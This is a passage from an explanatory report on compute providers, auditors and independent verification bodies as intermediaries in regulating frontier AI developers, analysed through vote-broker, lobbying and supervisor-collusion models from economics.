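# Compute Providers and Auditors as Intermediaries in AI Rule-Making

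## What intermediaries do between regulators and AI developers

A regulatory intermediary is a third party that helps a regulator reach, monitor or influence those it regulates. Airlines act as intermediaries when they check passengers' identities, keep records on them and deny some of them boarding. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites airlines as a precedent for artificial intelligence (AI). The main candidates for the role in AI are the firms that supply the computing power on which models run and the outside bodies that examine the companies building them. Many of these parties have their own interests in the content of the rules and the results of the checks.

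A few companies, called developers here, train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Regulators need help because most of what they would want to know about these models is stored on the developers' own machines or known to their staff. Governments therefore rely on what developers report about themselves. Heim and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because developers have growing incentives to hide unwelcome results, and the European and American rules of the time had no practical means, such as random spot-checks, of catching a false report.

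Outsiders can still test the products a company releases, and most third-party assessment works this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a private auditing profession. But someone testing a chatbot from outside cannot tell under what conditions the developer ran its published safety tests, or whether it softened or left out bad results. Publishing everything would not solve this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

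Regulators often also lack a standard for judging AI risks. Under Canada's toy safety standards, a doll fails if a flame travels 127 millimetres along its outer fabric in seven seconds, with the fabric at 45 degrees. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both call for developers to identify and reduce risks, but neither specifies how to measure a risk or what level is unacceptable. An intermediary in AI may therefore have to supply the facts and the standard for judging them, which gives it a good deal of influence over both.

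### The three-party model

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a chain of regulator, intermediary and target, rather than the usual two parties of rule-maker and rule-taker. An intermediary is any party that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to change what the target does. It can be a company, a campaign group or another public body. In an example from *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (Abbott et al., 2017), the US Food and Drug Administration engages private auditors to monitor food imports and empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors, so the chain can have more than three parties.

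The regulator has the authority to make a rule binding and to officially back an intermediary's verdict. The target, here the AI developer, has the information and must comply. The intermediary supplies what the regulator lacks or could get only with more difficulty. Abbott and colleagues sort these contributions into operational capacity (above all, access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy. A single intermediary seldom has all four in full. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit jobs, in either direction, which suggests that both recruit from the same small pool of experts. Intermediaries also usually need the developer to grant them the access that makes them useful.

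Either the regulator or the target can appoint the intermediary. A regulator may hire or license one, or create one where none exists. A target may choose its own, as a company chooses its legally required external auditor. Sometimes nobody appoints one, but a regulator forces companies to disclose information and relies on campaigners to read it. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) stress in *Enriching the RIT framework*, their concluding article on the model, that much depends on who selects the intermediary, because intermediaries have their own goals.

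Those goals matter most for capture, by which Abbott and colleagues mean that one party dominates another and restricts its freedom to do its regulatory job. In the standard example, an industry captures its regulator. An independent intermediary can make that harder by watching both and publicizing what it sees. But it also gives the industry another way to influence the regulator. A regulated company can capture the intermediary, most easily when the company pays for the checks and can choose among competing checkers, and the intermediary can then recommend the rule changes the company wants.

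Intermediaries can also capture regulators to serve their own interests. Inspection firms prefer auditing documents to auditing in the field because it costs less, so they press for rules that documents can satisfy. Credit rating agencies are the best-known case of an intermediary with lasting power over the system it serves, which Kruck (2017) calls arguably excessive. A regulator can also dominate its intermediary, for instance by setting one up mainly to appear to be taking action.

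### The intermediaries in AI

A compute provider is a firm that owns data centres and supplies computing power for training or running AI, either to customers or to itself. Heim and colleagues include firms that mostly supply themselves, such as Meta, so that a developer cannot escape a rule by calling its computing internal.

A compute provider can use billing records and basic data on how its hardware runs to work out how much computation a customer has used, and can probably tell whether the job was training a large model or serving a finished one to users. It cannot see which data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless it has access to the customer's code and data. It can withhold computing power, which is a more direct sanction than any auditor has. It can also keep quiet about what its records show, and may have a financial reason to do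 so because its customers pay it. The customers who matter most for frontier rules are few and spend enormous sums. Some are also the provider's partners. In 2024, Heim and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's collaboration with Microsoft and Anthropic's ties with Amazon and Google.

They propose that providers should act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and in some cases enforcers. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the idea from training to inference, which means running a finished model, because the same firms supply the machines for both. It concludes that this kind of intermediation is necessary but insufficient. A regime that relies only on the big cloud companies misses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run elsewhere. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that measuring a training run does not.

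An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer against a stated standard and signs a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors interview staff and examine a model's internals, the training process, governance records and the company's allocation of computing power. How reliable the conclusion is depends on how much of this access the auditor gets. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The first matches the best current practice, in which the auditor still takes much of the company's information on trust. Only at the fourth could the auditor rule out that the company had materially deceived it. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

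An auditor can refuse to sign off, but it can also leave out a bad finding, and a developer may reward it for doing so. Under the client-pays arrangement, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit.

An assessor, or evaluator, investigates a developer's models or safeguards, whether or not there is a fixed standard to measure them against. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements are for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to internal systems or staff. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models from partway through training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI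 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets the limits. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

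An assessor can withhold its participation or the reassurance the developer hoped to get from its report. Payment varies by contract, and Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke, with terms the public rarely sees. Even an unpaid assessor would depend on the developer for access, and without that access it could test only publicly available products.

An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses or designates to verify AI developers. California wrote the category into law in September 2026 with Senate Bill 813. CIO Dive reported that a second act, passed alongside it, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates as IVOs auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, and it must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The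 developer hires the IVO and may pay it market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Because no developer has to hire one, an IVO sees what a willing client shows it, and a developer that does not want to risk a refusal can skip verification.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

All of these bodies can help make rules by supplying information about what is feasible, drafting text, or brokering deals that the sides would not have reached alone. They can also help enforce rules by keeping records, running checks, and refusing service or approval to those who fail.

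Abbott and colleagues concentrate on the second job, the work that begins once a regulator has adopted a rule. They add that the two jobs come to overlap, because an intermediary's experience informs the next version of the rule. In California, they overlap from the start. The state agency is to consult AI auditors and IVOs, as appropriate, when it sets the criteria for becoming an IVO, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies.

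Developers also propose terms for the evaluators who check them. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a framework for legislation that would require developers of advanced AI to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish largely what they liked, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the Californian bill, sets out the terms.

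A party can be good at brokering a rule and bad at enforcing it. A broker must have something to offer each side, and an open interest in the outcome need not disqualify it, because the others know what it wants. An enforcer has to convince people who cannot see the evidence themselves. A cloud company might contribute a great deal to drafting a reporting rule and still be an unconvincing source of evidence against its largest customer.

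### Policy stakes and stakes in the finding

It is therefore not very informative to say that an intermediary "has a conflict of interest". Much depends on what the interest attaches to.

A policy stake is what a party gains or loses from the content of a rule. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece for *Fortune*, finds a "giant loophole" in the deal. As the piece discloses, Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Tighter terms would probably bring more business to firms like hers that carry out such assessments, whatever any single assessment concluded, though her criticism may still be right. Potential clients have policy stakes too. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the amendments to Senate Bill 813 that made clear that developers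 need not engage an IVO.

An intermediary has a stake in a finding when it gains or loses from the conclusion of a particular check. If an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, and the developer can give next year's contract to another auditor, the first auditor risks losing money by reporting what it found but would lose nothing by writing a milder report. California's ban on fees that depend on the result does not by itself remove this stake, because the loss comes through the next contract. The statute's broader conflict-of-interest criteria might cover it, depending on how the agency writes them.

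The two stakes can conflict within the same firm. An auditor may want a law that makes audits compulsory and demanding, because that enlarges its market, but may also want each audit to favor the client so that it keeps its market share. Anthropic's proposed test of independence requires that the evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and that the individual reviewers have no major conflicts. This test mainly concerns the audit's findings, so an evaluator could pass it and still campaign for a stricter law.

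An intermediary's stake in policy can also give it a stake in its findings, even when the party under scrutiny pays it nothing. An assessor that favours tighter regulation may gain from an alarming report, and a compute provider that opposes a reporting threshold may gain from finding that none of its customers has crossed it.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence on how intermediaries with a stake in the outcome behave comes from outside AI. Bargaining models show, under stated assumptions, when a middleman with a policy stake can get a law passed and at what cost. Collusion models do the same for an inspector that hides its findings in return for a benefit from the party it inspects. Cloud companies and AI auditors may or may not satisfy these models' assumptions.

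Field experiments change one feature of an arrangement, such as who picks and pays the auditor, and compare results with and without the change. They come closest to showing cause and effect, but their settings are very different from frontier AI. Statistics from credit ratings, inspections and company audits cover many more cases but are harder to interpret, because clients who seek out a lenient checker may differ from other clients in unrecorded ways.

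Technical analysis can establish what a compute provider is able to see or stop, but not whether it would choose to. Statutes set out who may appoint, pay and dismiss an auditor, though practice may differ. The most direct evidence of what outsiders can find inside AI companies comes from the reports of assessors who worked there in 2025 and 2026. These reports are few, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the assessors' findings also go out of date quickly. Records of ownership, funding and lobbying identify who stands to gain from which rule, but other evidence is needed to show that the prospect of gain altered a check.

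## Bargaining models: when a middleman can broker a law

A party that cares which policy wins can still broker a rule, and in one model of legislative deal-making only such a party can. *Power brokers* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2016) studies legislatures in which parties privately trade votes for favours, and finds that middlemen emerge robustly. A middleman acquires voting power from one side and passes it to another that would not have dealt with the first directly. It gives out more in favours than it receives.

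*Power Brokers*, the working-paper version (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2015), starts with actual deals. When Argentina privatized its national oil and gas company in 1991, Néstor Kirchner, then a provincial governor, brokered the agreement that secured the oil-producing provinces' support in the Senate. Bill Clinton recalled that he and Al Gore had to make deals on a wide array of issues to pass the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Iaryczower and Oliveros use these cases to motivate their model but do not test it on them.

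### Vote trading without middlemen

Most formal work on bargaining in legislatures follows Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), which models members as making proposals and voting on them in sequence, each seeking benefits for their own district. Suppose three members have to divide a budget of 1. A random draw picks one of them to propose a division, and they vote on it immediately. If the proposal fails, a new draw follows and each member can expect a third of the budget. That third is worth δ/3 today, where the discount factor δ is the present value of 1 received a round later. The proposer therefore offers one colleague δ/3, offers the other nothing, and keeps the rest, which is about two thirds of the budget when δ is close to 1.

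The proposer makes its offer to the whole coalition at once, so nobody can broker a deal between members. Iaryczower and Oliveros object that this rules out intermediaries "by fiat".

The other standard approach treats votes as goods with a market price. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, give an example with three voters. Maud and Mary prefer option M, which is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary. Eve prefers option E, which is worth 30 to her. Majority rule picks M, although E is worth more in total. Votes are hard to price here because Eve needs only one more to win. Once she has it, the remaining vote cannot change the result, and its owner would sell it at any positive price. At a price of zero, Eve still wants a vote, but nobody offers one.

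Casella and colleagues restore a market equilibrium by letting traders randomize their demands and by rationing votes when supply and demand don't match. Whenever voters trade in that equilibrium, one of them ends up with a majority of the votes and dictates the outcome. In their laboratory markets, dictators emerged less often than the theory predicts, but the rate rose with experience and reached 80 per cent in small markets and late trials.

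A broker has no role in such a market, because everyone trades at one posted price and the models do not allow a buyer to resell. The models also have only two options, and Iaryczower and Oliveros (2013) note in an early draft of *Power Brokers* that a broker cannot exist in that case. With three parties, the would-be broker prefers the same option as one of the others. If it agrees with the party selling its votes, it does not want the policy to change. If it agrees with the final buyer, it can itself enact the option they both prefer, so it has nothing left to sell.

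### Three parties and a sale of votes

Iaryczower and Oliveros replace the posted price with private meetings. Three parties, A, B and C, each have some votes and a favourite policy (zA, zB and zC respectively). A status quo, worth 0 to everyone, stays in place until somebody enacts a policy. In each round, two randomly chosen parties meet, and one of them may offer to buy the other's votes or sell its own. The price is a transfer, meaning money, a tax break or some other favour. A party that sells its votes drops out of the negotiations and votes as the buyer instructs.

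After each meeting, a party with a majority may either enact its favourite policy, which ends the game, or keep negotiating, which leaves the status quo in place for another round. Much of the model depends on this choice, because a broker has to hold a majority for a while without using it.

In the main case, A has the majority from the start. It could enact zA immediately without negotiating with anyone, so a deal has to offer it something better.

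Whether two parties can strike a bargain on their own depends on what the authors call dominance. Party i dominates party j if i would pay more to have its own policy instead of j's than j would pay for the reverse. Writing ui(x) for what policy x is worth to party i, the condition is

ui(zi) − ui(zj) > uj(zj) − uj(zi).

The two parties' joint payoff, Sij(x) = ui(x) + uj(x), is then higher under zi than under zj. If the party with the majority dominates the other party, the latter cannot offer enough to change its mind. In the main case, A dominates both B and C, and C dominates B. A would enact zA if it faced only B or only C.

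A broker equilibrium is a set of strategies in which B buys A's votes whenever the two meet and then sells the combined votes to C. While all three still hold votes, C trades with neither A nor B. If a meeting fails, A keeps negotiating and does not enact its policy. At every point, each party must make its best choice given what the others will do, and that choice may depend only on who currently holds which votes and who is meeting whom. The definition excludes direct trade between A and C so that B does not merely pass along a deal they would have made anyway.

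### What each party expects from the deal

The parties compare what a trade brings now with what they can expect by waiting. Calculating the value of waiting starts with the final negotiation, in which B has bought A's votes and faces C. If B is willing to keep waiting when talks fail, the status quo remains until B and C agree. They therefore share SBC(zC), the joint value to them of C's policy, according to how often each gets to make the offer. B makes the offer with probability ρBC and C with probability ρCB, so B can expect ρBC × SBC(zC).

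One step earlier, A and B know this. If A sells to B, their joint value is

Π = δ[uA(zC) + ρBC × SBC(zC)].

When they meet, whoever makes the offer gives the other just enough to accept and keeps the rest of Π. Let pAB be the chance in any round that A and B meet and A makes the offer, and pBA the chance that they meet and B makes it. The expected payoffs at the start are then

- WA = pAB × Π / υ
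- WB = pBA × Π / υ
- WC = δ(pAB + pBA) × ρCB × SBC(zC) / υ

where υ = (1 − δ) + δ(pAB + pBA). The divisor accounts for delay, since A and B may need several rounds to run into each other. As δ approaches 1 delay costs nothing, and A and B simply divide Π in proportion to pAB and pBA.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are calculated from Iaryczower and Oliveros's formulas and do not appear in their paper. All meetings are equally likely, each party in a meeting is equally likely to make the offer, and δ is close to 1. The three parties value the policies as follows:

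| | zA | zB | zC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −5 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 23 | 25 | 28 |

A would lose 8 if zC replaced zA, and C would gain only 7. If only A and C bargain, C cannot pay A enough to switch, so A enacts zA. The dominance relations of the main case all hold, because A would pay 9 to have zA instead of zB, while B would pay 8 for the reverse, and C would pay 4 to have zC instead of zB, while B would pay 2 for the reverse.

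The switch from zA to zC is also worth 6 to B. Together B and C gain 13, more than A's loss of 8. But no party meets both of the others at once, so the deal has to go through in two steps, and A has to believe that the second step will follow.

C's policy is worth 32 to B and C together, and each can expect half of that. So Π is −4 + 16 = 12, WA and WB are 6 each, and WC is 16. The broker equilibrium exists if these values satisfy six conditions.

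| | What has to hold | In symbols | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | A would rather keep negotiating than enact its own policy | uA(zA) ≤ δWA | 4 ≤ 6 |
| (2) | B, once it has A's votes, would rather wait to sell to C than enact its own policy | uB(zB) ≤ δρBC × SBC(zC) | 10 ≤ 16 |
| (3) | A and B do better jointly if A sells to B than if A buys B out and enacts zA | SAB(zA) ≤ Π | 6 ≤ 12 |
| (4) | A and B do at least as well jointly by trading now as by waiting | δ(WA + WB) ≤ Π | 12 ≤ 12 |
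| (5) | A and C do better jointly by waiting for B's deal than by settling on zA | SAC(zA) ≤ δ(WA + WC) | 21 ≤ 22 |
| (6) | B and C do better jointly by waiting than by trading with each other and leaving A to enact zA | SBC(zA) ≤ δ(WB + WC) | 19 ≤ 22 |

Condition (4) holds with equality only because delay is free in this limit. With any cost of delay, trading now is strictly better.

So B pays A 10 for its votes and now has a majority. It could enact zB, which it values at 10. Instead it sells to C for 8 and also gets zC, which it values at 8, for a total of 16. The 10 it paid A doesn't affect this choice, because that money is gone either way.

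| | Payoff from zC | Net transfer received | Total | Payoff if A had enacted zA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | +10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 8 | −2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 24 | −8 | 16 | 17 |

C gets the policy it wanted most but pays 8 for a change it values at 7, so it ends up slightly worse off than if A had ignored everyone and enacted zA. C agrees because zA is no longer the alternative by the time it negotiates. B has the votes and is prepared to withhold them, so if C refuses to pay, the status quo continues, which is worth nothing to C. Iaryczower and Oliveros note that in general the final buyer may gain or lose from the broker's presence, while the original majority party always gains.

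### Good deals and bad ones

In the example, the three parties' payoffs total 28, compared with 23 if A had enacted zA. In the main case, the parties' total payoff is always higher in a broker equilibrium than under the majority party's policy.

The deal may leave the three parties worse off than they could be. Delay is wasteful, since A could hand its votes to C when they meet and save everyone the wait for B. Even when delay does no harm, the chain can end in a policy worth less in total than another. Iaryczower and Oliveros give payoffs for which C's policy passes and is worth 525 to the three parties together, while B's policy would have been worth 1,010. The dominance comparisons in their illustration are exact ties, but the waste does not depend on ties. If zB in the example above were worth −3.2 to A, 9 to B and 22.8 to C, all six conditions and all the dominance relations would still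 hold. The deal would deliver zC, worth 28 in total, although zB would be worth 28.6.

A broker's success in getting a rule passed is therefore weak evidence that the rule was the best one available. Everyone who traded did so willingly, but each trade was between two parties, and neither had to consider its effect on the third.

### How special the conditions are

The example has little slack. If δ falls below about 0.988, A and C do better to settle on zA at once and the deal never starts. Iaryczower and Oliveros prove, however, that brokers do not depend on carefully tuned numbers. For given meeting chances and a given δ, some set of payoffs supports a broker equilibrium exactly when

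(1 − δρBC)υ ≤ δ²(pAB + pBA × ρCB).

As δ approaches 1, this always holds for any pattern of meetings, so A and C still need B however often they meet. Away from the edge of the permitted range, brokering remains possible after small changes in payoffs and meeting probabilities. Where a broker equilibrium exists, it is the only equilibrium that leads to C's policy.

The parties' preferences can be ordinary. Suppose that policies lie on a line, say from a lax rule to a strict one, and that each party likes a policy less the further it is from that party's ideal. A broker is possible here, but only if its ideal is closer to C's than to either A's or the status quo.

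Most of the assumptions about dominance can also be dropped. Brokers can exist when B or C dominates A, as long as C still dominates B. If C did not, B would keep the votes it had bought and enact its own policy.

The result also extends to legislatures in which no party has a majority. Iaryczower and Oliveros report that this is true of 45 per cent of seat distributions in presidential democracies and 57 per cent in parliamentary ones. The broker may then have a different reason for paying. B could save money by selling its votes straight to C, but C would sell them on to A, and A would enact something B dislikes. B gives up transfers to prevent this.

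These results show that, for every pattern of meetings, some preferences would produce a broker when the parties lose little enough from delay, but they don't establish how often real parties have such preferences.

### Why the broker needs a stake

In the main case, the broker must strictly prefer the final policy to both the status quo and the policy of the party that sold it the votes. In the example, B values zC at 8, zA at 2 and the status quo at 0. The paper also shows that B and C each always pay out more than they receive, on average. Numerical searches gave the same results for the other starting distributions of votes and dominance relations.

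This result follows from adding up the payoffs when δ is near 1. Delay then destroys nothing, so WA + WB + WC equals the total value of zC to the three parties. A and C will wait for the broker only if they expect at least as much together as zA would give them, so uA(zA) + uC(zA) ≤ WA + WC. Since A dominates C, zA is worth more to the pair than zC is, and A and C must together receive more than zC itself gives them. The difference can only come from B, so B's total, WB, is less than uB(zC), the value of the policy alone to B.

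A must also prefer waiting to enacting zA, so uA(zA) ≤ WA. When A and B are equally likely to make the offer, WA equals WB. Putting this together gives

uA(zA) ≤ WA = WB < uB(zC).

In the example these are 4, 6, 6 and 8. Now suppose B has no policy stake, so every policy is worth 0 to it, the same as the status quo. A deal would then require uA(zA) to be below 0, but A prefers its own policy to the status quo. Changing the relative chances of making an offer alters how A and B divide Π, but does not make the deal possible.

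The same thing happens if we set all of B's payoffs in the example to 0. A and C would then settle on zA, because together they would get 21 from settling and only 16 from waiting for the deal.

A small interest in the outcome would not be enough either. Under these equal chances, the broker must value the final policy more than A values its own, because C cannot make up A's loss alone.

Brokering can also fail because B values zB too highly. If zB were worth 13 to B instead of 10, B would lose 5 by letting C have its way, and C would pay at most 4 to avoid zB. B would therefore keep the votes, and A, foreseeing this, would not sell in the expectation of getting zC. So A has to know enough about B's interests to trust it with a majority. In the model, B makes no special promise and has no reputation to protect, so A can rely on B to sell the votes on only if doing so is better for B than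 the alternatives.

An intermediary company with no preference between the options would have no reason to contribute anything to the deal. If a company does have a preference, the other parties need to know what it wants most and whether it would take that for itself given the chance.

### Middlemen in goods markets

A used-car dealer makes money by buying cars at one price and selling them at a higher one, and does not care who ends up driving them. Economists who study such middlemen have therefore looked for the advantage that lets them earn this margin. Iaryczower and Oliveros list several from that literature: the dealer may be the only link between buyer and seller, spread the cost of inspecting goods over many sales, save people the trouble of searching for each other, or have a good position in a network of traders.

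B has none of these advantages, since A and C meet as often as A and B do and everyone has the same information. B buys votes for 10 and sells them for 8. A dealer would go out of business this way, but B also benefits from the policy, and A can charge B for that benefit in advance.

A firm that takes fees from both sides of a legislative deal and has no preference about the outcome is not a broker in this model. The dealer's model may still describe other things that AI intermediaries do, such as selling computing power or audits.

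### Middlemen who carry information

Lobbyists bring lawmakers information more often than votes. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, model this kind of middleman. A lobbyist knows the true state of the world, one of n possibilities, and a policymaker does not. The policymaker can keep the status quo or adopt one of n policies, each suited to a different state. The policy that fits the state is better than the status quo, and any other policy is worse. The lobbyist wants the highest-numbered policy it can get, whatever the state.

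The middleman might be a chamber of commerce or a think tank. It receives the lobbyist's report, which it cannot check, and then sends the policymaker a message, following a rule that it committed to beforehand and that can involve chance.

A middleman that randomizes can help even when nobody verifies the lobbyist's report. The policymaker has reason to distrust the lobbyist, who would always like to claim that the state calls for the top policy. If the two talk directly, the policymaker can believe the lobbyist only if every message the lobbyist uses gives it the same payoff, since otherwise it would always send the one with the highest payoff. With a middleman, the messages that reach the policymaker can give the lobbyist different payoffs, as long as every report the lobbyist makes gives it the same payoff on average. The middleman equalizes these averages by sometimes sending a message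 that the lobbyist does not like.

A small case, computed from Corrao and Dai's set-up, shows how this works. There are three equally likely states. A policy that fits is worth 1 to the policymaker, one that misses by one step is worth −3, and one that misses by two steps is worth −5. The lobbyist's payoff is the number of the policy adopted, or 0 for the status quo. By talking directly, it can get no more than 1. Now let the middleman recommend policies with these chances:

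| Lobbyist reports | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Status quo | Lobbyist's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 14/21 | 5/21 | 2/21 | 0 | 1.43 |
| State 2 | 0 | 15/21 | 0 | 6/21 | 1.43 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 10/21 | 11/21 | 1.43 |

The lobbyist does equally well with every report, so it has nothing to gain by lying. A policymaker who hears "policy 3" can infer that the state is 3 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6. At those odds, policy 3 and the status quo have the same expected value for the policymaker, who is therefore just willing to adopt it. In exchange for this credibility, the lobbyist loses out more than half the time when the state is 3.

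Corrao and Dai show that, apart from borderline cases, such a middleman helps the lobbyist when the policymaker's initial beliefs cannot be split into beliefs that would each justify one of the lobbyist's two favourite policies. This happens more often the more a wrong policy harms the policymaker. A middleman that could verify the state, and would disclose it by a rule that suits the lobbyist, would help in still more cases. In the example, it would raise the lobbyist's average payoff to about 2.24. Corrao and Dai prove that whenever such verified disclosure gives the lobbyist more than direct talk, unverifiable reports give the lobbyist less than verified disclosure would, whatever rule the middleman uses.

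This middleman has no votes, pays nobody and needs no policy stake of its own. In the model, it works in the lobbyist's interest. The model's result depends on the middleman sticking to its rule for what to pass on. Corrao and Dai assume that it does, and suggest that a long-run reputation or an automated system could provide the commitment. A cloud company or audit firm that briefs legislators on what is technically feasible is closer to this middleman than to the vote broker, and lawmakers would want to know whose rule it follows.

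### Brokers from outside the legislature

In Iaryczower and Oliveros's model, the broker does not have to be a member of the legislature, and the results do not change if it starts with no votes of its own. An interest group allowed into the backroom negotiations can do everything an inside party can, except sell votes at the start. They mention the American president as the usual outside broker, with Clinton's part in NAFTA as the example, although the president's veto means the model would need some adapting.

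In principle, a compute provider or an auditing firm could be B. We would have to check the lobbying record to see whether any AI intermediary has played this part. A company cannot own a senator's vote, so to fit the model it would need a bloc's commitment to vote as it directs and the freedom to pass that commitment on to someone else. The model does not describe getting two sides into a room or drafting a compromise that both can accept, though such work may be useful.

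It also assumes that such commitments are binding. If A could take B's 10 and then vote as it pleased, B would not pay. Related work suggests that the timing of payment matters too. In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zápal (2019) study a leader who approaches legislators one at a time, without a middleman, to pass a policy that they oppose. If she pays only once the policy comes to a vote, she can get their support for almost nothing whenever the policy passes, because each legislator she approaches knows that she could manage without him. If she pays on the spot, she may have to compensate some of them fully. She is still better off paying on the spot, because money already spent does not make her less willing to go on, and she can pass policies that she could not have passed with promises. Chen and Zápal also assume that a legislator who accepts an offer votes accordingly.

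*Power Brokers* also assumes that everyone knows what every policy is worth to everyone else. This is a strong assumption for AI rules, where a company may have good reason to hide how much a reporting threshold would cost it. If A could not tell whether B's favourite policy was worth 10 or 13 to B, selling would be a gamble for A. The model has only three parties, and Iaryczower and Oliveros leave open whether competition between several would-be brokers would make such deals harder to reach.

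The game ends once a party enacts its policy, and everyone receives the policy's full value from then on. A law that requires developers to report large training runs is different because its value depends on whether someone checks the reports. The model has no inspector, so it leaves out the possibility that a developer pays one to stay quiet. B's stake in zC makes A willing to trust B with a majority, but it gives nobody a reason to trust what B says about whether C later complies.

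## Models of checkers who can be bought

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published as a journal article in 1986) provides the standard economic model of an inspector who can be paid to stay quiet. A principal wants something done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In AI, these would be a government, a developer and an auditor.

### Paying the supervisor to report

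The agent knows how productive it is and the principal does not, so a productive agent can pass off an easy job as a hard one and collect the higher pay. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the agent's productivity and sometimes learns nothing. It can hide proof but cannot forge it, so it can lie only by claiming to have found nothing.

Suppose, to put simple numbers on this, that a job costs the agent 60 if it is easy and 100 if it is hard. A principal who cannot tell which it is must pay 100 to be sure of getting the job done, and an agent with an easy job gains 40. If the supervisor hands over proof that the job is easy, the principal pays only 60. The agent would therefore give the supervisor up to 40 to withhold the proof. To prevent this, the principal has to make honesty pay at least as well:

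reward for reporting ≥ agent's gain from concealment

With a reward of 40, the principal spends 60 + 40 = 100, which is no better than having no supervisor. It can recover some of this by lowering the supervisor's basic wage, since the supervisor may now earn rewards, but a supervisor who dislikes risk will want compensation for the uncertain income. Bribes may also be worth less to the supervisor than they cost the agent. If the supervisor values a secret payment of 40 at only 30, because someone might discover it, a reward of 30 is enough. The principal can also redesign the job so that the agent has less to gain from hiding the truth, though this usually reduces output.

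In Tirole's model, the principal can do no better than to offer contracts under which no bribe is worth paying. These contracts prevent bribery, but at a cost to the principal. A clean record among auditors would therefore not show that preventing collusion cost little. Tirole also concludes that coalitions can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication within an organization.

An agent can also pay the supervisor to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. If an AI assessor agreed to skip a test, there would be no suppressed result for a later investigator to find. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. That condition may not hold for frontier AI, where checks require scarce experts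 and access that the developer controls.

Rewards on Tirole's scale would also be hard to use in AI. If a failed audit delayed a model earning $50 million a month by three months, the developer would gain up to $150 million by concealing the failure, and the government would have to offer the auditor as much to report it. Such a reward would tempt the auditor to exaggerate, since an AI auditor often has to judge whether safeguards are adequate. Tirole's supervisor cannot exaggerate because it can report only what it can prove.

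### Gatekeepers

Governments more often rely on penalties. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might be able to prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper can stop wrongdoing by withholding cooperation, as when an accountant refuses to sign a company's accounts, whereas a whistleblower reports it to someone else.

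Kraakman's case for making gatekeepers liable rests on four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could turn.
- Legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A compute provider can prevent little by cutting off a developer's machines if the developer can move the run to another provider or its own data centre. An auditor's refusal to sign matters only if the developer needs the signature and cannot get it from another auditor. Making compute providers liable for things they cannot see, such as a skipped safety test, would mostly lead them to turn away customers or demand access to private code.

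Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators already require large firms to police other companies. The firms must include a right to inspect in their contracts and pressure or punish the violators they find. This helps regulators with few resources, but Van Loo warns that a badly designed scheme creates broad, unaccountable authority. For a cloud company, that authority would include the power to cut off a developer that competes with its own AI business.

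### When reputation keeps a rater honest

Checkers often reply that they don't need bounties or liability, because they would have no business if nobody believed them. Economists have studied this defence most closely for credit rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay. The issuer (the company or bank that sells the bond) usually pays for the rating.

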